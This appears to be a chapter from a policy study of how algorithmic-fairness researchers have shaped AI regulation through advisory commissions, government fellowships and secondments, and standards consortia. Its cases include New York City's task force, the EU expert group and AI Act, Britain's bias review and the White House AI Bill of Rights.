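A commission's mandate, usually a law or an executive order, sets its questions and deadline. An official then chooses the members and often receives their report. Members tend to be volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere, so government staff arrange the meetings, prepare the background papers and often write the first drafts.

Some public inquiries can legally compel witnesses and documents, but most advisory commissions can only request them. Once the members agree on a report, the government decides what, if anything, to do with it, and is rarely required to reply. A professor who serves on a commission for eighteen months may therefore have a weaker legal claim to a response than someone who submits a substantive comment on a US agency's proposed rule.

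According to The Fulcrum, US federal commissions must open their meetings to the public, announce them in the Federal Register, and disband after two years unless the government renews them. Outsiders can therefore follow the discussion, but nobody has to act on it.

### New York City's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. It would have required agencies to publish the source code and let the public test the systems. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft required a public list of every system instead of the code. By December negotiators had removed the list too, leaving only a task force to study the subject. The council passed the bill 47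 to 0, and it became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

This history comes from *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" in which outside groups gave their own account of the task force. Rashida Richardson edited it for the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University.

The law gave the task force 18 months to answer six questions. Two were about fairness: how the city could tell whether a system disproportionately affected people of a particular race, sex, disability or other protected group, and what it should do for anyone harmed. The others covered which systems to include, how people could get an explanation of a decision, what the city should publish, and whether it could archive its systems. The city did not have to follow the recommendations, and it could withhold proprietary information and anything whose disclosure might interfere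 with law enforcement.

Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the members of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force in May 2018. Its official report (2019) lists 20 people. The three co-chairs were city officials, and six more officials came from agencies such as the police and education departments. The other eleven came from outside government. They included Solon Barocas, who had founded the conference now called FAccT; the computer scientists Julia Stoyanovich and Jeannette Wing; AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker; several civil rights lawyers; and the head of a technology industry association.

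Fairness researchers were very well represented on the task force, and members from outside city government held a majority. But that majority had little influence, because city officials ran the process and the task force recommended only what its members could agree on. In a letter on the NYCLU website, researchers and advocates, including Narayanan, had advised the mayor not to appoint the police department or the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, but both got seats.

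### Eleven months without an example

By April 2019, members of New York City's task force had not seen any of the city's systems. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) complained that the city had ignored numerous requests and had suggested only the day before that it might provide two examples. The city cited privacy and security, but Stoyanovich and Barocas replied that members could weigh those concerns against transparency only if they knew some basic facts about actual systems. At the same hearing, the chair said that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems, even for the task force.

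The members had no legal power to demand one. Agencies were also used to keeping their vendors' technology secret, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who had attended some of the meetings, was harsher, saying that the administration did not want anyone to hold it accountable. A city spokesman replied that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and had misrepresented the process. Outsiders can't easily check Cahn's claim about motives, but Stoyanovich and Barocas, who were full members, had told the council much the same about the missing information.

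The task force had also tried to use fairness research directly. Researchers had recently proposed "model cards", short standard documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. The task force adapted these into "ADS Cards" (for automated decision systems), which asked agencies for specific details about their systems. Stoyanovich and Barocas thought the cards were promising, but the city had the task force abandon them at the start of 2019. The two said the reasons remained unclear.

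Members eventually worked out a procedure for legal approval and reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. None of the four appears in the recommendations. Richardson, who wrote before the official report came out, mentions selective information about only one system.

### Eighteen months on a definition

The law defined an automated decision system as any "computerized implementations of algorithms" used to make or assist in making decisions. Taken literally, that includes a spreadsheet that adds up a column if a clerk acts on the total. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that every harmful system would be reviewed. Others thought a broad definition would overwhelm the agencies and make any recommendation impossible to carry out. After months of debate, they gave up on writing a new definition and listed features that would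 make a system a higher priority, such as the use of personal data and the size of the possible harm.

The dispute mattered because a narrower definition could have left out important tools. Seattle officials, for example, did not think of their licence-plate readers as AI, as Krafft and colleagues noted. But a list of the city's actual systems would have helped the members settle the dispute, because they could have asked which ones worried them. Instead they argued about hypothetical spreadsheets, while officials cited the unsettled definition as one reason why examples were hard to identify.

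O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, writes that the task force's ambitions had narrowed by the end to defining which systems needed oversight. This is slightly unfair, because the final report did address the other questions, though it mostly left them to a new central office that the city was to create. On disparate impact, the office would develop a procedure that compared, at a minimum, "differences in outcomes and differences in error" between groups. In the earlier hiring example, these two kinds of comparison gave different answers. The task force did not suggest which comparison should count, how large a gap would matter, or what would justify one.

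The group had collected more than 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public. Some members wanted more specific advice, and some wanted the new office to have enforcement powers. Others objected that detailed advice would suggest more certainty than they had. The report acknowledges that consensus sometimes meant choosing "more generalized recommendations".

De Blasio released the report in November 2019 and created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*, Whittaker said that the report could have been written without a task force. A week after its release a council member, Peter Koo, introduced a bill to make agencies report their systems every year, and a version of it became law in 2022. The city therefore did get something like the list that the council had dropped in 2017, but through ordinary legislation. (The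 council also went on to pass a law requiring bias audits of hiring software.)

Richardson and the other contributors concluded that such a body needs legal authority to obtain information about every system, with no exemptions for particular agencies. It also needs money to hire independent experts and to compensate members whose regular jobs don't pay them to take part. The contributors weren't neutral, since their coalition had campaigned on the issue from the start and Whittaker had helped found the institute that published their report. But the official report confirms the dispute over examples and the failure to agree on a definition, so the case for access does not depend on trusting the critics.

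### The EU expert group and "ethics washing"

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, before deciding how to regulate AI. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 people from companies and industry lobby groups among the 52 members, but only four experts in ethics. Ten organisations worked on consumer protection or civil rights.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed several, including autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the Commission published in April 2019, contained neither the term "red lines"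 nor "non-negotiable". Members told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives had pushed to remove the terms.

That account comes mainly from people who lost the argument, and the industry lobbyist they most criticised declined to comment. Industry wasn't responsible for every cut. A section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious, was removed after two academics in the group threatened to resign over it.

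Metzinger called the process "ethics washing". According to Times Higher Education, he meant that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. Weiss described a similar practice, in which agencies fund studies to deflect criticism. In extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines vague and short-sighted but still the best in the world on the subject.

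The ethicists grew more frustrated in February 2020, when the Commission set out its plans for regulation in a White Paper. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results or sent members a copy. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They also complained that the Commission had ignored a proposal for 720 new professorships in AI ethics, which could have benefited their own field.

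### What passed into the AI Act

The ethics debate did not prevent regulation, if that was what companies intended. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The expert group's guidelines had listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency, and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". According to *From Bias to Accountability* (2025), legislators turned these into binding duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. For example, developers of hiring software must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

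The group's own text has a weaker status. Legislators described its seven principles as non-binding in Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, part of the introduction that explains the law's purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that Recital 165 encourages companies to adopt further requirements from the guidelines voluntarily. There is also no required fairness metric. The binding duties have not yet taken effect, and the National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

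Three of the four red lines returned in some form in the Act, which bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act does not cover military systems. The expert group's second report, in June 2019, had recommended a ban on one kind of scoring, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* describes the same report's support for rules that depend on how risky a system is, an approach the Act follows.

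It is hard to say how much of this the group caused. Civil rights organisations and members of the European Parliament also campaigned for bans, and Commission officials might have chosen risk-based rules anyway. The European Commission calls the group's work "central" to its approach, but it has an interest in showing that it listened to the experts it appointed. The seven requirements are the best evidence of the group's influence, because anyone can compare its list with the articles of the Act. But other people spent years drafting and negotiating those articles.

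### Britain's bias review

The British government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 as an advisory body within its digital department, with a board of outside experts. Ministers asked it to investigate bias in algorithmic decisions and promised to respond publicly to its recommendations. Its *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, published in November 2020, covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government.

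Because correcting a disparity can carry legal risk, the centre asked the government to explain how Britain's Equality Act applies to algorithms, including how organisations could collect data on race or sex to measure bias and which corrections the law allows. It also recommended requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use in significant decisions about individuals.

Officials were slow to act on the disclosure recommendation. In November 2021 they published a standard form that public bodies could use to describe their algorithmic tools, and in February 2024 the government required central departments to use it. This was close to the list that New York's members had wanted, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025.

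The government once planned to give the centre a basis in statute but never did. The centre's outside board was gone by September 2023, and in February 2024 the government renamed the rest the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the science and technology department. The centre's main recommendation on transparency became compulsory that same month.

### The US national committee

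A statute also offers only limited protection. Congress provided for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Under the act (available on GovInfo), the commerce secretary chooses the members after considering suggestions from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientists, the military and law enforcement. The first topic on the committee's list is American competitiveness. The committee began with 27 members, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*.

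The committee did take up matters close to fairness. Its documents, as listed by NIST (2025), the federal standards institute, include recommendations on how agencies buy AI and on a "rights-respecting" way to apply the institute's guidance on AI risks. FedScoop (2025) reported that in January 2025 the committee approved ten priorities for the new Trump administration, presented as ways to keep the country's lead in AI.

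It has shown little sign of activity since. In July 2025 the committee's page at NIST listed no scheduled meetings. NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) reported that the administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, though it is unclear whether this one is among them. The administration did terminate a committee on the responsible use of AI in government, which had started work around October 2024. Its members received a termination email the following February.

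The national committee is probably dormant, although the law that provides for it was still in force in January 2026. That month, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) announced a hearing to help prepare a bill renewing the law. Even with the law in force, an administration that doesn't want the committee's advice can stop scheduling its meetings.

### Eighteen state reports

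With little federal legislation on AI, many states have set up their own committees. *Regulating AI* found such committees in 31 states and examined the reports that 18 of them had published. It compared these reports with research using a database of AI risks drawn from 65 research documents.

Discrimination and toxic content came up in 11 of the 18 state reports (61%) and in 70% of the research documents. This gap is small, since two more state reports covering the topic would have closed it. But half of the state reports mentioned that AI may work less well for some groups than for others, compared with 17% of the research documents. That fits Narayanan's view that the idea of biased algorithms has spread widely among policymakers.

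But the first test counted any mention, however brief, so the researchers also measured depth. For each of nine areas, such as health or government services, they scored every report from 0 to 2 on its discussion of AI's benefits and again on its discussion of risks. Government services got 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture. Across all nine areas, the difference between benefit and risk scores was far larger than chance would explain.

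This second result is more reliable. The comparison with research is uneven because the database contains only documents written to classify risks, while some of the state reports are five pages long and also cover other topics. The depth scores compare benefits and risks within the same reports, so report length can't explain the difference.

The committees also tended to treat bias as a fault in an individual system, and usually proposed a risk assessment of the model as the remedy. They seldom asked what to do if nobody has the data needed to improve a model, or if the inequality comes from policing, housing or lending itself. Green criticizes fairness research on similar grounds, so the committees may have adopted the field's habits along with its vocabulary. They could reasonably reply that their states had asked them about AI, not housing policy.

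The mix of participants may help explain the emphasis on benefits. Of the 35 outside participants who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Eleven of the 18 committees also had economic growth as part of their mission, which partly committed them to a favourable view of AI from the start.

Many of the recommendations were for more study. Vermont's committee advised against new state regulations for the time being, and Connecticut's group proposed a permanent committee. Colorado's group could be more precise because it was examining a law on algorithmic discrimination that the state had already passed. It said the law needed to define more clearly which decisions counted as "consequential".

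### Features that go with influence

A link to legislation seems to matter most. The EU group produced its list of requirements while the Commission was working towards a law, so officials had an immediate use for it. Colorado's committee had a text to correct. In New York, the council had removed the disclosure rules from the bill before the task force existed, and the task force had no draft to advise on.

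How much an advisory body needs the legal power to inspect systems depends on what it is asked to do. The EU group did not need it because the European Commission wanted principles, which members could write without seeing any company's software. New York's members had to recommend how the city should manage its own systems, so they needed to know what those systems were. None of these bodies had a clear legal power to inspect systems, so the cases show the problems caused by lacking that power but not how well it would work. Even with it, agencies might have delayed or claimed an exemption.

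There is even less evidence on whether requiring governments to respond to reports has any effect. Britain's promise to reply may have helped the disclosure recommendation survive, but the government was free to reply without acting. A duty to give reasons would at least make it harder to ignore a report quietly, and it would add little burden.

A handful of cases is too few to separate the effect of these features from the effect of the politics around them. The Commission wanted to regulate AI, while New York's administration had opposed the disclosure bill from the beginning. A government that is open to advice is more likely to connect a commission to a bill, share information and answer the report, so all three features may be signs of that openness rather than causes of influence. These cases are also among the best documented, and nobody knows how many obscure commissions had the same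 powers and achieved nothing.

The American states would allow a better comparison, since 31 of them have set up committees on roughly the same subject. *Regulating AI* cites research that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But states that already want to regulate AI may be more likely to set up committees. Researchers would need to record each committee's powers and its links to bills, then track what the legislature did with its advice, including in the 13 states whose committees had published no report.

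## Fellowships, secondments and temporary government posts

Members of an advisory commission usually keep their regular jobs and see officials only at meetings. A fellowship or secondment (a temporary posting away from one's regular employer) puts a researcher in the office where people are drafting the bill. If an aide needs to know by the afternoon whether a clause on hiring software makes sense, the researcher can answer in time. This removes much of the problem with timetables, but only until the posting ends.

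### Who pays, who employs and for how long

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who employs | Usual length | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS fellowship (US) | Scientific societies, foundations or the host agency | Usually nobody; the fellow gets a stipend | One year | Advise a congressional office or agency |
| TechCongress fellowship (US) | TechCongress, from donations | Nobody; the fellow gets a stipend | 10 to 12 months | Research, draft bills, prepare hearings |
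| Intergovernmental Personnel Act posting (US) | The home institution and the agency, by agreement | Usually the home institution | Up to two years, plus two more | Lead projects, but not rate federal staff |
| UKRI policy fellowship (UK) | Mainly the research councils | The university | About 18 months | Research inside a government department |
| Parliamentary PhD placement (UK) | The student's research funder | Nobody; the student remains a student | About three months | Write a briefing for Parliament |
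| Direct temporary appointment | The government | The government | Until the term or the administration ends | Whatever the post allows, including drafting policy |

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest of the American schemes, which has placed scientists and engineers in government since 1973. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives 148 fellows for 2025–26, of whom 102 went to executive agencies and 38 to Congress. Six of those in Congress belonged to a special group of AI experts. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF) among the host agencies for 2026–27. AAAS's *Who We Are*, an undated page, gives more than 250 fellows a year, but that may include people renewing for a second year, so the difference doesn't prove that the scheme has shrunk.

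Partner societies pay for some of the congressional fellowships. According to the University of Illinois' *Now Open*, the American Physical Society offered a stipend of $88,992 for the year starting in September 2026, but only to its members who are US citizens.

TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists with members of Congress and committees, where they do much the same work as other congressional staff. Khan reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme has placed nearly 140 people since 2015. For 2026, it paid experienced fellows $96,750 and others an annual rate of $73,500 for ten months. It wanted up to 20 fellows, half for each party, and placed 15. According to the postings in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, eight worked for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. This rough party balance is valuable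 because Republican committees cite much less science than Democratic ones, and an adviser in a Republican office can pass on research even if nobody cites it.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, lists the terms on its *Intergovernment Personnel Act* page. A borrowed professor usually stays on the university's payroll, and the university and the agency negotiate who pays. OPM tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs. Doctoral students who work as research or teaching assistants are ineligible.

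Agencies make limited use of this scheme. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, covers four agencies that appeared to be frequent users, including the Defense Department and NASA. Together they borrowed at least 519 people over five years, always under 1% of their civilian staff. Only 41 federal employees went the other way, because agencies felt they couldn't spare anyone for that long. The total across government is unknown because OPM's records are incomplete, and OPM disagreed with GAO's recommendation to fix them.

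In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, has offered policy fellowships since 2021, with a few dozen places in each round. Fellows prepare for a few months, spend about a year in a government department, and then have time to share the results. PhD students can spend three months at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, where they typically write a four-page briefing for members of both Houses. CAPE, a programme of English universities, also paid for shorter placements. A PhD placement suits a student who wants to learn how Parliament works, but three months is too short to follow a bill from start to finish.

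A direct appointment gives a researcher more authority than any of these schemes does, because the researcher becomes an official. The best-documented example in fairness research involves two computer scientists.

### A test for disparate impact

In 2015 Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and three co-authors published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. Software can treat men and women differently even after the column for sex is deleted, because other columns, such as gaps in employment, may reveal an applicant's sex. The paper therefore proposed measuring how well a model could predict sex from the rest of the application. Its error measure averages the share of women the model classifies as men and the share of men it classifies as women. Random guessing would give an error of 50%.

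To connect this measure to the four-fifths rule, they treated the hiring decision as a guess of each applicant's sex. In the earlier example, the software selected 30% of men and 22% of women. Suppose someone guesses that every selected applicant is a man and every rejected one a woman. The guess is wrong for the 22% of women who were selected and the 70% of men who were not, so the average error is 46%.

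If the software had selected 27.5% of the men, it would have met the four-fifths rule exactly, and the error would have been:

(22% + 72.5%) / 2 = 47.25%

Any software that selects 22% of women and breaks the rule must therefore produce an error below 47.25%. So if no model can guess sex from these applications with an error that low, no software that selects 22% of women from the same information can break the rule. An investigator could check the data this way without seeing the vendor's model.

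The paper also described a way to repair the data by adjusting the other columns until they no longer reveal sex, while keeping the order of applicants within each group. Like much early work, it defined disparate impact by the four-fifths rule, the mistake that Watkins and Chen later criticised.

### Inside the White House science office

Venkatasubramanian joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, in May 2021 and stayed for 15 months. Friedler took leave from Haverford College to become OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, a new post, according to the college's *Sorelle Friedler Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Both worked under Alondra Nelson, a sociologist on a two-year leave from a research institute, the American Institute of Physics reported.

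The team's main product on algorithms was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of its five principles is protection from algorithmic discrimination.

The section on discrimination, archived as the White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, contains several ideas familiar to fairness researchers. It tells developers to test whether anything in their data correlates with demographic information, and to remove any proxies they find. This addresses a concern similar to the 2015 paper's, but the check is weaker than the paper's test because five columns may each correlate only slightly with sex and still reveal it when a model combines them.

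The section also calls for a "broad set of measures", including parity between groups and calibration. These metrics can conflict, and the Blueprint doesn't say which should take priority or give a threshold like the four-fifths rule. It tells developers to compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. This resembles the legal search for a less discriminatory alternative but leaves out the employer's needs.

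The Blueprint also draws on research about measurement. It cites a study of a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than white patients who were similarly ill. The Blueprint warns developers against predicting a substitute for something they can't observe. The same warning would apply to a hiring tool that predicts supervisors' ratings.

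The 2015 paper's repair method is missing. Adjusting applicants' data by sex could easily have raised the same legal objections as correcting scores by group, but the reason for the omission may be simpler, such as a preference for advice that a non-specialist could follow.

None of this proves that the ideas came from Friedler and Venkatasubramanian. Lawyers and regulators worried about proxies long before 2015, and many people worked on the text. The White House also held public sessions, requested written comments on biometric technology and consulted agencies throughout. But Friedler and Venkatasubramanian could contribute their knowledge of which academic ideas were ready to use.

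Venkatasubramanian also learned things he could hardly have found in the literature. He said in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022) that what makes sense for health diagnostics often doesn't work for tools used in court. He told Hendrix, in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), that the team tried out draft ideas on agencies to see whether they made sense there, and he described how the Department of Labor and the EEOC divide responsibility for hiring. The policy researcher Alex Engler added in the same interview that the EEOC can act against employers who use a product like HireVue's, but not against the vendor. This matters to anyone designing a test for hiring software, because the employer may not have the model.

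The team covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, whether or not anyone called it AI. This avoided the trouble over definitions that had occupied New York's task force. Venkatasubramanian gave the example of a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in jail before trial. He thought the EU, which was then drafting the AI Act, had made "a big mistake trying to define AI".

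Working inside government had its own restrictions. OSTP can't make rules, and its staff could speak to regulators only with lawyers present. Some colleagues initially asked why the team was so negative about technology. The Blueprint took more than a year of work and was not binding. Engler, who broadly supported it, thought it was therefore probably a mistake to call it a bill of rights, and saw a "somewhat disconcerting gap" in its plans for law enforcement.

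### What became binding and what was rescinded

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the follow-up instructions from the White House budget office both built on the Blueprint, according to *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024). Friedler also contributed to policy on the federal government's own use of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sorelle Friedler*.

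The budget office issued its memo, M-24-10, in March 2024, and federal agencies had to follow it. For AI that could affect people's rights, an agency had to consider whether the model might use other attributes as proxies for a protected characteristic. It had to test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. An agency that couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the system for decisions. The Blueprint's section on discrimination goes through the same steps in the same order.

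This is the closest example of a fairness paper leading to a binding rule through its authors. But the memo covered only the government's own systems, so it would not have helped the applicant whom a retailer rejected after a video interview.

The rules also didn't last. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day, 20 January 2025, and in April the budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21. The new memo still requires testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, and effects on civil rights are one reason to classify a system as high-impact. But it dropped the section on equity and algorithmic discrimination, including the duties to look for proxies and to compare groups. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with the original memo, so those duties were in full effect for about four months.

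The Blueprint had no legal force, so there was nothing to rescind. It remains on an archived White House site, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

The general approach of testing a system before use, monitoring it afterwards and letting a person intervene lasted best. The instructions about group differences, which owed most to fairness research, disappeared. Venkatasubramanian had said in 2022 that supporters shouldn't wait for "one big thing to happen" and should take the principles to state legislatures and civil society. That now looks like good advice, since a president can't revoke a state law by executive order.

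### Advisers at an enforcement agency

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, took a similar approach. In November 2021 its chair, Lina Khan, brought in three advisers on AI from the AI Now Institute: Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. The FTC can order companies to hand over their records, a power that New York's task force, on which Whittaker had sat, did not have. Engler mentioned that the FTC had used this power on payment companies such as Venmo.

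The advisers didn't stay long. By the autumn of 2022 Whittaker had left to run the messaging organisation Signal, and Kak and Myers West had gone back to lead AI Now. In August 2022 the FTC asked the public whether it should write rules on commercial surveillance, including questions on algorithmic discrimination, but it never proposed a rule on discrimination. Nobody outside the agency can tell how much of the August document the advisers wrote, or whether the rule would have gone further if they had stayed. But finishing a rule usually takes longer than a one-year appointment.

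### When the expert leaves

Staff turnover affected the Blueprint too. Venkatasubramanian left two months before it was published, and Nelson left the following February. Nelson told Axios that it was a good moment to "leave that work for others to do" (*OSTP official Alondra Nelson to step down*, 2023). Friedler was still in post that winter, and she presented the Blueprint at Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). These overlapping appointments kept some of the knowledge in the office for longer.

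Former officials can also keep advising policymakers. Venkatasubramanian testified to the EEOC after leaving the White House (EEOC, *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*), and in October 2023 he advised senators at *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023).

 

He advised the EEOC as a witness after he had left his White House job. The university may get most of the lasting benefit. He said that the job had been "life altering" and that he now thinks constantly about the links between research and policy. Agencies have few ways to keep an expert on loan, since OPM discourages them from offering a permanent job.

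### Who gets a place

The four agencies that GAO audited mostly arranged their postings through existing collaborations or personal contacts, not open advertisements. This speeds up recruitment, but a researcher whom nobody in the agency knows will probably never hear of the opening. Oduro, Meyer and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Troubling translation* that academics may not know about the existing routes into government.

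Money further limits who can take these posts. NASA officials told GAO that some universities couldn't afford their share of the cost of a posting. TechCongress and AAAS take open applications, which helps people without contacts, but someone with a family may still hesitate to move to Washington for a ten-month stipend.

### Outside money and conflicts of interest

A person on loan to a federal agency has to follow many of the same ethics laws as its permanent staff. For example, a professor on loan can't take part in a matter in which the home university has a financial interest. Even so, GAO noted that in 2017 the NSF's inspector general had called for better controls on such conflicts of interest. Energy Department officials also said that some candidates had declined postings because the rules restricted what they could do afterwards.

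Fellowships raise a different problem, because a donor with an interest in legislation may be paying someone who helps to write it. Politico published three reports on this:

- In March 2022 it reported that a charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of OSTP, the office that was then writing the Blueprint.
- In October 2023 it described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Critics said that the network drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias.
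- In December 2023 it reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to fund AAAS's group of AI fellows in Congress.

None of these reports showed a fellow changing a bill to please a donor. The organisations said that funders didn't direct the fellows' work, and a congressional office that can't afford an AI expert may reasonably prefer a subsidised one to none. Donor funding is more likely to affect which subjects get an expert. If donors pay for fellows who know about catastrophic risk and nobody pays for fellows who know about hiring discrimination, an office will hear more about catastrophic risk, however honest each fellow is. Publishing the funders of every placement would at least let outsiders check for this.

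### The losses of 2025

Elections end political appointments, and everyone who takes one knows it. In 2025 the new administration also cut the supposedly non-political posts.

The NSF relied heavily on borrowed academics, whom it calls rotators. A staff memo in May 2025 set out plans to cut the agency's temporary workforce, including rotators and visiting experts, from 368 to a "target of 70", according to FedScoop's *NSF announces RIF plans, in-person policy and equity division elimination*. The agency would let their terms expire. The memo, NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), also included plans to move rotators out of the agency's senior executive posts within 30 days.

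Agencies lost permanent staff too. The journal *Science* calculated that the NSF had a net loss of 205 employees with science or engineering doctorates between January and November 2025, or 40% of the 517 it started with. Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), which reprinted the analysis, reports that relatively few of the departures across the agencies studied were formal layoffs. AIP reported that NIST, which had published guidance on identifying bias in AI, shrank by 17%, compared with about 10% for the whole federal civilian workforce.

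The government also lost software specialists. In February 2025, 21 employees of the former US Digital Service resigned together after the administration based Elon Musk's cost-cutting project there. In March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team that built and repaired software for other agencies.

Few of these people worked on fairness, so the figures don't measure the loss of fairness expertise. They do suggest that agencies have fewer people who could read a technical paper, question a vendor or supervise a visiting researcher. The administration still sought AI expertise, though not necessarily to look for discrimination. The NSF memo listed AI first among the priorities for its 70 remaining temporary posts, and in December 2025 OPM announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms.

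### Whether newer AI fellowships cover fairness

GovAI, a research organisation that started at Oxford University, mainly studies the governance of the most advanced AI systems. Its seasonal fellowships pay for research and training, not for a government post. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows who worked on supervised projects between January and April. GovAI's Washington fellows chose their own projects in autumn 2025, according to its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). These terms don't exclude fairness research, but a fellow studying hiring software would be working outside GovAI's main interests.

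The Accelerator Fellowship Programme at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI began closer to the subject. Its four senior inaugural fellows included Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who worked on bias in AI systems, Nelson, who worked on putting AI ethics frameworks into practice, and Yuval Shany, a lawyer who worked on digital human rights and an AI bill of rights. The eleven other fellows listed in the programme's *Meet Our Fellows* work on a much wider range of topics, including digital democracy, humanitarian aid, and AI in therapy and elder care. Of all 15, only Buolamwini lists bias as her topic, though someone working on domestic workers' rights may well encounter it.

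The congressional schemes show a similar pattern. TechCongress's descriptions of what its 15 fellows for 2026 work on include export controls, data centres, privacy and AI ethics, but none mentions discrimination, bias or civil rights. AAAS lists employment among the issues for its AI fellows in Congress, alongside privacy, intellectual property and innovation, so a fairness researcher could fit the scheme, although AAAS doesn't reserve a place for one.

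## Consortia, expert panels and technical standards

Fellows who learn how an agency works usually leave within a year or two, but consortia, expert panels and standards committees can last for decades, and researchers can take part while keeping their university jobs. Standards committees have the most power of the three. In the EU, a company that follows certain standards is presumed to comply with the law unless shown otherwise.

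### Relationships instead of translation

An intermediary is a person or organisation that passes knowledge between researchers and policymakers and puts them in contact. Oduro and colleagues studied two American intermediaries, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative. They argue that research reaches policy through relationships with policymakers, and that the common advice to "translate" findings into simpler writing isn't enough.

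Their main concern is sociotechnical research, which treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as a single system. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term to a coal mine just after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output, but unhappy miners slowed down and wiped out the gain. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that the miners had taken pride in their small, stable teams, which were paid by weight. The machines had broken up those teams, a problem that testing the machines could not have revealed.

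A researcher studying the retailer's video interviews this way would watch how recruiters use the scores and check whether a rejected applicant can reach a person. The results would depend heavily on local detail, so an official would probably learn more by talking to the researcher than by reading a one-page summary.

The federal standards institute, NIST, announced the consortium in November 2023 to help develop guidelines and measurements for AI. It started with about 200 members and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Only organisations can join, and each must sign a legal agreement naming everyone who contributes, even temporarily or informally (NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*), so a professor can't attend even one meeting without being named in an agreement.

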